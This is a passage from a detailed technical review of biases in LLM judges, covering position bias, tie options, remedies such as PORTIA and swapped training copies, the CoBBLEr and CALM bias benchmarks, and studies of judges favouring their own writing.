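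The result for the quality gap is partly circular. Shi and colleagues define the gap as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and they count every inconsistent pair as half a win. If a judge is consistent on only 40% of pairs, the other 60% add 30 points to the win rate, which must then lie between 30% and 70%. The measured gap therefore can't exceed 20 points, however much the answers differ in quality.

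*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* avoids this problem by setting the difficulty before any judging. It has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, and in the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The table gives the flip rates of six of its thirteen judges, counting a tie in only one order as a flip.

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
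|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |

All thirteen judges were less consistent on the hard pairs. People were too, with verdicts that differed between the two orders on 33.2% of the hard pairs and 14.5% of the others. A different person judged each order, so the human figures include ordinary disagreement between people. The models' figures also include some random variation.

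### Do stronger judges outgrow it?

The table partly supports the idea that position bias fades as models improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the thirteen models, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. But Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, was more consistent than GPT-5 Chat. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more consistent on MT-Bench than its successors GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

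Two studies from late 2026 add further exceptions. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian, and kept each summary to about a tenth of the article's length to reduce the effect of length. Four judges then compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. One version of the prompt put the article before the summaries, and the other put it after them. The columns for the favoured position and the forced-choice flip rate come from runs in which the judge had to name a winner. The last column comes from runs that also allowed "Equal", where a tie in only one order counts as a flip.

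| Judge | Layout | Favoured the first | Favoured the second | Flip rate, forced choice | Flip rate with "Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | article first | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | summaries first | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | article first | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | summaries first | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | 42.8% |
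| GPT-5-mini | article first | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | summaries first | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | article first | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 38.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | summaries first | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 31.4% |

GPT-5-mini did about as well as the older GPT-4o-mini under forced choice, though the researchers had set GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort to minimal. In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article can reverse a judge's preference.

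That pattern doesn't hold in *BayesJudge*, which also put the source text first. All three of its judges leaned towards the second summary, which was further from the text. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the second summary in both studies. The table counts only pairs whose result depended on the order. The last column applies the study's estimate of each judge's bias to two equally good summaries, ignoring ties.

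| Judge | Favoured the first | Favoured the second | Mixed | Chance that the first of two equal summaries wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | about 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | about 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | about 45% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never chose the first summary in a close comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nearly neutral, although DeepSeek-V3.1 had been the most biased judge in the other study. The two studies used different prompts, so this doesn't prove that DeepSeek fixed the problem. In BayesJudge, the judges could declare a tie but had to reply with a single letter, so Haiku might do better if it could reason first.

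Stronger judges are therefore often more consistent, but a recent release date or a large size doesn't guarantee consistency. Most of the newer judges here are cheaper models, which researchers like for bulk grading, and there is less evidence on the strongest models. Chatbots' answers are also improving. If two chatbots' answers become harder to tell apart as fast as a judge gets better at telling them apart, the judge's flip rate may not fall at all.

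### What a tie option changes

In the study of Guardian summaries, adding "Equal" as an option raised the flip rate in six of eight settings, even though allowing a tie should help a judge that can't tell two answers apart.

With the article first, the option to declare a tie reduced the share of pairs on which GPT-5-mini picked the same position in both orders from 27.1% to 12.8%. But on another 26.4% of pairs, it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. The option therefore removed many outright reversals but added a larger number of these milder inconsistencies.

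DeepSeek-V3.1 rarely used the "Equal" option. With the article first, it did so on one pair out of 1,200, yet its flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. Changing the instructions alone made it pick the first summary more often.

The tie option worked better when the judge also wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing them. In this test, the judges compared the summaries separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. Adding both the tie option and the analysis to this procedure cut the flip rate by 44% to 65% in all eight settings. Part of that improvement comes from how high the flip rate was without them. With the article first, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 73.8% to 36.0%, but it had been only 28.0% when the model simply picked the better summary overall.

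The judges' gain in consistency also came largely from ties. They declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner twice on only 9% to 29%. Ties may be correct for summaries of similar quality, but the study had no human verdicts to check them against.

In a separate test of accuracy, reported in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 74.2% to 73.2% on RewardBench and from 80.0% to 78.1% on MT-Bench when the prompt allowed a tie. On this evidence, a tie option changes the kind of inconsistency without making the judge more accurate.

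### Proposed causes

One common explanation for position bias is that GPT-style models process text from left to right. The model has no access to the second answer when it processes the first, but it does have access to the first when it processes the second, so it treats the two differently even before comparing them. The Guardian study cites research showing that this kind of attention favours earlier text, but didn't test the explanation itself.

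The strongest evidence about the cause of position bias comes from recent methods that alter the attention or position signals inside a model. Shi and colleagues describe these methods as effective in eliminating the bias, but researchers can't use them on closed models such as GPT-4. Left-to-right reading can't explain the direction of the bias on its own, because GPT-5-mini's preference reversed when the article's position changed between first and last, even though the model reads left to right in both cases.

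Another explanation is that judges choose by position when they can't see a difference in quality. The higher flip rates on hard pairs fit this well. The Guardian study tested it by measuring how similar the summaries were. Average similarity was 0.876 for pairs with a flipped verdict and 0.868 for the rest, a negligible difference. The test is weak, because two summaries can use much the same words and still differ in quality. The difference between criteria is better evidence, since even with written analysis and a tie option, the median flip rate was only 4.0% for fluency but 42.7% for informativeness, where a judge has to decide which missing facts matter more.

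Training data may also contribute. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) trained Vicuna models to imitate GPT-4's verdicts. On its 5,000 test pairs, GPT-4 favoured the second answer slightly more often than the first (8.1% of pairs against 6.1%). A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3,500 examples favoured the first on 19.8% and the second on 6.7%, so it can't simply have copied GPT-4's bias. The preference may have come from Vicuna, which also favoured the first answer in the MT-Bench study. With 100,000 training examples, the model favoured the first answer on only 12.3% of pairs. Training therefore affects the bias, but these results don't show which data create it.

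*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* proposes that judges change their criteria from pair to pair. In its test of this idea, the judge wrote one set of criteria per question and used it for every pair. Inconsistency fell by 16.1%, so shifting criteria seem to explain some of the inconsistency but far from all of it.

### PORTIA: comparing the answers in pieces

Swapping the answers does not change how sensitive the judge is to their order. In *Split and Merge*, Li and colleagues tried to reduce that sensitivity with PORTIA, which cuts both answers into pieces and places matching pieces next to each other.

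PORTIA divides each answer into $k$ parts of roughly equal length, cutting only between sentences. With $k = 2$, the judge would see the first half of the short basil answer, the first half of the long one, then the two second halves. The judge compares the answers in both orders, and PORTIA accepts the verdict if it is the same each time.

If they disagree, PORTIA looks for better places to cut. It tries the possible combinations and scores each pair of matching parts by the words they share:

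$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{\max(|S_1|, |S_2|)}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sets of distinct tokens (roughly, words) in the two parts. PORTIA keeps the cuts with the highest total similarity and has the judge compare the answers in both orders again. If the verdicts still disagree, PORTIA returns no verdict.

Li and colleagues had six models each judge 640 pairs of MT-Bench answers in three formats, which they report as 11,520 answer pairs. The table shows consistency before and after PORTIA for three of the judges.

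| Judge | Names a winner | Scores each answer | Rates both on one scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.1% → 88.6% | 39.2% → 54.8% | 78.9% → 98.6% |
| Claude 2 | 28.3% → 83.3% | 47.3% → 65.2% | 50.6% → 94.8% |
| Qwen | 63.1% → 78.1% | 52.7% → 71.1% | 8.1% → 9.4% |

PORTIA raised GPT-4's consistency from 93.4% to 97.0% when GPT-4 named a winner. The gains are large for some judges, but part of them may come from giving the judge a second attempt. A judge that chose between two answers at random on every call would be consistent on 50% of pairs with one attempt and 75% with two. PORTIA also doesn't use fewer calls than a swap, since it needs at least two per pair and sometimes four.

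There is some evidence that PORTIA also improves the verdicts. GPT-3.5 with PORTIA agreed with GPT-4 on 88% of verdicts, at about a tenth of GPT-4's cost. In a study by Li and colleagues, five people agreed with GPT-3.5 using PORTIA more often than with GPT-4 alone. That sample is too small to settle whether GPT-3.5 with PORTIA is a better judge than GPT-4.

### Training on swapped copies

Zhu and colleagues addressed position bias during training. For each example, they added a copy with the two answers and their GPT-4 scores swapped, so that the same answer won in both positions. The trained model could then judge each pair in a single call.

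With 3,500 original examples, adding swapped copies raised the 7-billion-parameter model's consistency from 73.5% to 78.9%, but its agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%. On 5,000 pairs, that is about 270 more consistent results and about 30 more matches with GPT-4. The swapped copies therefore did little for accuracy, at least as measured by GPT-4's verdicts.

Training and testing with reference answers helped more than the swapped copies did, raising consistency from 73.5% to 81.2% and agreement from 75.9% to 80.2%. However, the two agreement figures may not use the same standard, because GPT-4 had produced new verdicts using the references. The largest JudgeLM model, trained with all the remedies, reached 91.4% consistency, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4.

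Specialised training doesn't always make a judge more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared six trained judges with their base models. Five were more consistent on the hard pairs, but JudgeLRM-3B's flip rate rose from 68.7% to 75.7%.

### Warnings, explanations and self-criticism

Warning the judge about position bias is the easiest remedy, but it barely helped GPT-4 in the MT-Bench study, even when the prompt also asked for an explanation.

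Asking for an explanation before the verdict has mixed effects. In a test of JudgeLM's 7-billion-parameter model, it cut the gap between bias toward the first position and bias toward the second from 13.1 to 4.5 points. But consistency rose by less than a point, so the explanation mostly spread the bias more evenly over the two positions. Agreement with GPT-4 fell slightly. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that explanations made severe position bias more common.

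Criticism can also raise the flip rate. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested ChatEval's debates, which include a critic as one of the roles. With Qwen3-4B, the flip rate rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on easy pairs and from 38.6% to 65.1% on hard ones. With the larger Qwen3-30B, it rose on easy pairs but fell from 64.9% to 51.8% on hard ones. The test didn't measure whether the debates changed accuracy, which had barely changed in the original ChatEval study.

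## Real model names against neutral aliases: the CoBBLEr benchmark

The judges in these position tests saw neutral labels such as "Assistant A". *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) also tested judges with prompts that named the models that wrote the answers. Its benchmark, CoBBLEr, has six tests of bias and uses 16 models, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT, as both writers and judges.

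Each model answered 50 questions. Half came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and half were yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as "Is basil safe from Hypervitaminosis D?" The first fifteen models gave 105 pairs of answers per question, or 5,250 in total, and the sixteenth was added later. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, with a reference answer, and picked the more coherent response. It could reply only in the form "System _ is better", with no explanation or tie.

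### Why "System Star" and "System Square"

The standard prompt labels the two answers "System Star" and "System Square". Koo and colleagues don't explain why they chose shapes, but shapes avoid any preference for a particular letter. Shapes also have no natural order, so each answer can keep its alias when the answers swap positions. Real names would let a model's reputation influence the verdict.

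In CoBBLEr the aliases move with the answers, so reversing the order makes both swaps of the additive model at once. A judge that picks the first answer in both orders must be following the position, since the alias in first place has changed. But the benchmark has no test that exchanges the aliases while the answers stay in place, so a judge that always picked "System Star" would look perfectly consistent. A judge might do this because "star" is also a word of praise.

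### The naming test

The naming test repeats the comparisons with real model names instead of aliases. Koo and colleagues use the term "compassion fade" for a change in a judge's behaviour when it is shown recognisable names. In psychology, the term refers to people's sympathy weakening as the number of people in need grows.

The table shows how often each judge picked the same position in both orders. A judge that picks at random will choose the first answer both times with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, and the last answer equally often. Koo and colleagues simulated such a judge and got 24% for the first answer and 25% for the last.

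| Judge | Aliases: first both times | Aliases: last both times | Names: first both times | Names: last both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17% | 6% | 46% | 33% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 3% | 41% | 25% |
| Random judge | 24% | 25% | 24% | 25% |

Koo and colleagues count a judge as biased if it scores above the random level. That is a lenient standard, because a judge that considered only the text would score 0% in every column. With aliases, GPT-4 is below the random level in both columns, but it still chose the first answer in both orders almost three times as often as it chose the last answer in both orders.

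The flip rate is the sum of the two columns. It rose from 23% with aliases to 79% with real names for GPT-4, and from 41% to 66% for ChatGPT. Koo and colleagues conclude that real names "dramatically" influenced all the models, though they concede that random names might have had a similar effect.

### Why this doesn't show favouritism

The table pools all the pairs and counts only positions, so it doesn't show which models gained from being named. GPT-4 could have favoured famous names, obscure names or none.

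A strong preference for a name should make a judge more consistent, because the name stays with the answer when the order is swapped. Suppose a judge prefers the text of $x$ by 0.4 in log-odds and the first position by 0.9. The log-odds of $x$ are 1.3 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second, so the judge will usually pick whichever answer comes first. If the name on $x$ adds 1, the log-odds become 2.3 and 0.5, and the judge will usually pick $x$ in either order. Its position bias seems to shrink because it is now following the name.

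A name can also narrow the gap between two answers, if it makes the weaker one look better to the grader. But CoBBLEr used the models' true names, and the better-known models probably wrote most of the better answers, so favouring famous names should have widened more gaps than it narrowed.

GPT-4's result with names is also strange because it exceeds 25% in both columns. Under the additive model, a judge with the same position preference on every pair can exceed 25% in at most one column, because a preference for the first position can raise the first column above that level but pushes the second below it. GPT-4's preference would therefore have had to change direction from pair to pair.

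A scoring error is another possibility. With aliases, GPT-4 picked the same answer in both orders on about 77% of pairs. If the naming columns counted pairs on which the judge picked the same *answer* twice, rather than the same position, their total of 79% would mean the names hardly affected GPT-4's consistency. ChatGPT's figures, 59% and 66%, would also be fairly close. This is only a guess from the published numbers.

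The prompt with real names also added "(You)" to the judge's own answer, and it kept the verdict format "System _ is better" although neither answer was called a system any more. A fairer test would keep the format the same and compare how often each model wins with and without its name. It would also put the same name on different answers, since a model's real name otherwise appears only with its own writing.

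### The 2024 replication

Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, ran CoBBLEr on later versions of the two OpenAI judges, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-4-1106-preview, at temperature 0. They point out that position bias complicates the naming test, so they ran both answer orders with aliases and again with names, then compared the results. Koo and colleagues had made much the same comparison, but Sumita and colleagues used a cleaner prompt that left out "(You)" and asked for "Model _ is better", matching its answer labels.

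| Judge | Aliases: first both times | Aliases: last both times | Names: first both times | Names: last both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.0% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 7.3% |

The huge increase in GPT-4's flip rate did not recur. Its rate went from 15.2% with aliases to 13.5% with names. GPT-3.5's fell from 24.2% to 20.4%, but its preference moved from the first answer to the last, so the names did affect it. (The formulas printed for the naming scores, read literally, count pairs on which the judge picked the same answer twice. The low scores make much more sense as counts of positions.)

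This comparison separates the existing position bias from the change that came with the names. It doesn't show whether either judge favoured a particular model, because Sumita and colleagues also report only positions. The slightly lower flip rates could reflect a mild preference for some names, or just a clearer prompt.

### False majorities and irrelevant details

Two other CoBBLEr tests add a sentence about one of the answers. The bandwagon test adds a claim that most people prefer that answer, such as "85% of people believe that System Star is better." The distraction test adds an irrelevant detail, such as that System Star likes apples and oranges. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer mentioned in the sentence, so a random judge again gets about 25%.

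| Judge | False majority, Koo and colleagues | False majority, Sumita and colleagues | Irrelevant detail, Koo and colleagues | Irrelevant detail, Sumita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 21.4% | 0% | 0.7% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 86% | 52.4% | 6% | 0.1% |

When Koo and colleagues changed the number in the sentence to "0% of people", ChatGPT's score fell from 86% to 0%, so it was responding to the number. Vicuna's score fell just two points, from 81% to 79%, so it was apparently responding only to the mention of a system.

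GPT-4's score of 21.4% in the replication is below the random level but still substantial, because the judge changed its verdict to agree with an invented majority on about a fifth of the pairs. Sumita and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that named the bias, which reduced the score to 14.2% for GPT-4 and from 52.4% to 26.0% for GPT-3.5. The same kind of warning about order had little effect on position bias. The judge can disregard the single sentence that states a false majority, but every prompt has to put one of the answers first.

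Asking the judge to answer as most people would was a bad idea in this test. It raised GPT-3.5's score to 95.5%.

### Were people less biased?

Koo and colleagues also gave versions of these tests to crowd workers, who compared answers labelled "System A" and "System B". The figure for order bias is the higher of the two position scores.

| Judge | Order | False majority | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
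| Crowd workers | 20% | 47% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 86% | 6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 32% | 81% | 78% |

Koo and colleagues conclude that most models are more biased than people, and they use Vicuna for the direct comparison. But GPT-4 had lower bias scores than the workers on all three tests, and ChatGPT did on one. The workers may also have been a weak standard, since their order score was close to what random clicking would give and they agreed only modestly with one another. The workers didn't take the naming test, because Koo and colleagues assumed that model names would be unlikely to affect people.

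In a separate task, six workers ranked 13 models' answers to each question. Koo and colleagues compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the list. The workers' rankings had an average overlap of 0.54 with one another and 0.44 with the judges' rankings, which suggests that workers agreed somewhat more with one another than with the judges. The paper's abstract gives the second figure as 44%, but this is not the percentage of verdicts on which people and models agreed.

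### The CALM catalogue

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, extended the list to twelve biases in a framework called CALM. It keeps CoBBLEr's tests of order, names, majorities and distractions, and adds others, including tests of fake citations, emotional language, broken reasoning and notes about an assistant's supposed identity.

CALM makes one change to a prompt and measures how often the verdict stays the same, which it calls the robustness rate. It also runs the unchanged prompt twice, at temperature 0.7, to measure random variation. The table instead shows the share of verdicts that changed in each case.

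| Change to the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt again) | 9.4% | 14.4% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Real model names | 13.8% | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| Irrelevant detail | 28.7% | 27.1% | 21.0% | 12.2% |
| False majority | 31.2% | 36.2% | 20.9% | 39.0% |
| Answers swapped | 43.4% | 18.2% | 22.4% | 16.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict as often when a comparison was simply repeated as when it saw real names, so there is no sign that names affected it. For the other three judges, showing real names changed only about four to six more verdicts per hundred than repetition did. CALM's prompt, unlike CoBBLEr's, included an instruction not to favour certain names, which may have reduced the effect.

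Irrelevant details look much more harmful in CALM than in CoBBLEr, partly because CALM counts every changed verdict, including random ones, while CoBBLEr counts only pairs on which the judge chooses the mentioned answer both times. A detail that only makes a judge less consistent will therefore show up more in CALM.

Emotional language had the largest effect. When Ye and colleagues had a model rewrite the better answer in a fearful tone, GPT-4 Turbo kept its original verdict in only 25% of cases, compared with 92% when the worse answer was rewritten that way. The judge evidently marked answers down for the tone, which could change the winner only when the better answer had it. Some of that penalty is reasonable, since an angry or frightened explanation of a dictionary page can be worse for the reader even if the facts are right.

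### CALM with the judges of 2026

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff reran nine of CALM's tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five newer judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

CALM's released data always put the better answer first, so a judge that favoured the first position would look accurate instead of biased. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order. CALM also didn't specify which model names went with which answers. In their new naming test, they gave the worse answer the name of a strong current model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the better one the name of an old, weak model, such as Llama-2-7B. A judge influenced by reputation would then shift towards the worse answer, so this test can reveal such favouritism, which CoBBLEr's position counts can't.

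Their measure of bias, the excess, is the share of verdicts that change when the prompt is altered minus the share that change when the same prompt is repeated. They call a judge biased only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the excess is above 5 percentage points.

By this rule, none of the five newer judges was biased by position, false majorities or model names. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 more of their verdicts per hundred than repetition did, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. Small effects may remain, because an excess of a few points doesn't count as a bias.

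The position result looks better than those from the summary studies, but Lukassen and colleagues had the judges explain their reasoning first and used pairs in which one answer was supposed to be better. A researcher comparing two similar models still has good reason to run each pair in both orders.

The tests of names and majorities may also be too obvious for current judges. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claim that 90% of people preferred the other answer and dismissed it, writing that popularity "is not a measure of accuracy". This is good judging, but it doesn't show how the model would react to a subtler hint.

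Some of CALM's biases have not faded. Emotional language and an invented citation on the better answer each changed the newer judges' verdicts about as much as the older judges', though marking an answer down for a made-up source may be reasonable.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Most are language models retrained for this purpose. All eight had a position bias, five favored answers backed by a false majority, and three favored answers labeled with famous model names. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B. A false majority changed 26 and 27 per hundred of their verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 6 for Qwen itself. The experiment doesn't show whether the retraining or the lack of a written explanation caused the difference.

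## Judges and their own writing: swapped source labels and self-preference

CoBBLEr and CALM tested whether judges respond to the names of the models that wrote the answers. A judge can also favour its own writing when the prompt doesn't name the models, and swapping the answers' positions can't correct this.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on news summaries. They took 1,000 articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Every article comes with a human-written summary, which is one sentence in XSUM and a short list of highlights in CNN/DailyMail. Each model summarised the articles, then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote either.

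The judge had to answer "1" or "2" when asked either which summary it preferred or which one it had written. Its score is the probability it gave its own summary, averaged over both orders, so 0.5 means no preference.

| Judge | Preference: XSUM | Preference: CNN/DailyMail | Recognition: XSUM | Recognition: CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.912 | 0.672 | 0.747 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.582 | 0.431 | 0.535 | 0.481 |
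| Llama 2 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.514 | 0.505 |

GPT-4 preferred its own summaries on both collections, while GPT-3.5 did so only on XSUM. Llama 2 mostly chose by position, which averages out to about 0.5 over the two orders and makes it look impartial. Over both questions and both collections, GPT-4 reversed its answer on 25% of pairs when the order changed, GPT-3.5 on 58% and Llama 2 on 89%.

GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those written by people and the two other models. It did less well when shown a single summary and asked whether it was the author. It could still tell authors apart to some extent, but it leaned strongly towards answering no, even for its own summaries. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 leaned towards yes, whoever the author was. The type of text may also matter. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test with ten-sentence fables in which GPT-3.5 recognised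 its own text better than GPT-4, which was right less than half the time.

The study has no human ratings of these summaries, so GPT-4 may have preferred its own because they were better. As indirect evidence against this, Panickssery and colleagues note that when two models judge the same pairs, the scores they give themselves add up to more than 1, so at least one must be too high. But a judge that chooses by position gives itself 0.5 even when its summary is worse. If GPT-4 rightly gives its own summary 0.9 against Llama 2's, and Llama 2 chooses by position and gives its own 0.5, the total is 1.4 although neither favours itself.

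### Training a judge to recognise its own text

If judges prefer their own text because they recognise it, better recognition should strengthen the preference. To test this, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to pick out its own summaries, using 500 articles for training and another 500 for testing. They also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary.

| Training of GPT-3.5 | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN/DailyMail: recognition | CNN/DailyMail: preference |
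|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, on XSUM | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Recognition, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Length, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |

Self-recognition and self-preference rose together, even on the collection that GPT-3.5 hadn't trained on. Across all the trained versions, the two scores lie close to a straight line. Better writing can't explain the rise in self-preference, because the judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to the retrained models' summaries.

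The last row suggests a less interesting explanation for the straight line. After learning to pick the longer summary, GPT-3.5 scored below 0.2 on both recognition and preference for CNN/DailyMail. It may have kept picking the longer summary whatever the question, which would give these scores if its own summaries were usually shorter. The prompts are similar, since each shows an article and two summaries and asks for a "1" or a "2". A model trained to pick its own summary might likewise keep picking it when asked which one it prefers. The straight line would then show that training carries over from one question to another, not that recognition causes preference in an ordinary judge.

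Panickssery and colleagues say their experiments support the causal explanation but do not fully establish it. Most of the support comes from GPT-3.5, because Llama 2's scores were erratic after training.

### Exchanging the source labels

In the source-label experiment, which needed no training, Panickssery and colleagues repeated the preference test with a note in brackets giving each summary's source, in the form "(GPT-4's summary)". The labels were correct in one version and swapped in the other. The table shows the score of the summary the judge actually wrote, so a score below 0.5 with swapped labels means that the judge preferred the other summary, which was labeled as the judge's.

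| Judge | Collection | No labels | Correct labels | Exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 0.705 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.912 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM | 0.582 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.431 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 | XSUM | 0.511 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.505 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

When the source labels were swapped on XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own. GPT-4's score fell sharply, from 0.73 to 0.32, while GPT-3.5 ended up with almost no preference. On CNN/DailyMail, neither judge switched, and Panickssery and colleagues report no clear difference.

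In the additive model, these scores imply that the source label's effect on GPT-4 was about 0.87 in log-odds on XSUM and 0.33 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4's preference for its own text was about 0.12 on XSUM and 2.42 on CNN/DailyMail. These estimates are rough because they come from average scores, not individual pairs. The label pushed GPT-4 in the same direction on both datasets. On XSUM, GPT-4 had almost no preference for its own text, so the label decided the result. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 preferred its own highlights so strongly that a false label made little difference.

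So a source label can reverse a verdict when the judge has little preference between the texts. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 favoured itself, because it may have followed the "GPT-4" label as the name of the strongest model in the test. Reputation is a less plausible explanation for GPT-3.5, since GPT-4 was one of its rivals. But the published scores pool all three rivals, so GPT-3.5 could have gained against Llama 2 and people while losing to GPT-4. To separate self-preference from reputation, an experiment would need to test the judge's own name and other names on matched items.

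The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-4 relied on recognising its own text when there were no labels. Correct labels raised its score by less than 0.03 on both collections, which might mean that GPT-4 had already identified the author. But in that case false labels should have conflicted with what it recognised, especially on CNN/DailyMail, where it recognised its own text better. It isn't clear how a judge would resolve such a conflict.

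Adding labels greatly raised Llama 2's preference for its own summaries, and the increase was the same whichever model the labels named. The stated source can't explain the increase, so something else must have differed between the runs with and without labels.

### Familiar text and perplexity

A judge might favour its own writing without identifying the author at all. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges like text that is familiar to them, and measure familiarity by perplexity. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens in a text, the perplexity is

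$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the text has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means the text was easier for the model to predict. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model because it wrote them by choosing tokens it gave a high probability.

Wataoka and colleagues tested six open models as judges on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that users had already voted on. For each judge, they sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared the judge's choices with the users'. Most of the judges preferred the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer, and four of them did so more strongly than people. They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For four of the six models, the relation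 between perplexity and winning was much the same in both groups. For these judges, how predictable an answer is seems to matter more than whether the judge wrote it.

This evidence is correlational. Predictable answers may also be more fluent or more conventional, and a judge could score them higher for that reason. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they didn't test the explanation on the judge with the strongest self-preference in their study.

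That judge was GPT-4, which agreed with users in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%) when they preferred its own answer, but in only 118 of 278 (42.5%) when they preferred the other one. Wataoka and colleagues use the difference, 0.520, as their measure of bias.

An impartial judge could get nearly the same score. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90% of pairs, and users pick the worse answer 10% of the time. A judge that is always right will agree with users on 98.8% of the pairs where they picked GPT-4's answer, but on only 50% of the pairs where they picked the other answer, because half of those picks are mistakes. Its bias score is the difference, 0.49. GPT-4 may still have favoured itself, but its score of 0.520 is weak evidence of that, since users preferred its answers in 88% of the actual pairs.

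### The proxy test: would the judge accept anyone's mistake?

Several later studies avoid this problem by using only questions on which the judge's own answer is known to be worse, and they count it as self-preference when the judge picks that answer anyway. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) object in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that these are also the questions a judge is likely to misjudge. A model that couldn't solve an equation may well accept a wrong solution, whoever wrote it.

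Their proxy test measures this directly. Suppose the judge gives its own wrong solution a 45% chance of winning against a correct one. The researchers replace the judge's solution with a wrong one by another model, called the proxy, and keep the correct solution the same. If the judge gives the proxy's solution 42%, only the remaining 3 points can be self-preference. In symbols, for a judge's own answer $o_J$, a proxy's answer $o_K$ and a reference answer $o_R$,

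$$\Delta = s(o_J, o_R) - s(o_K, o_R)$$

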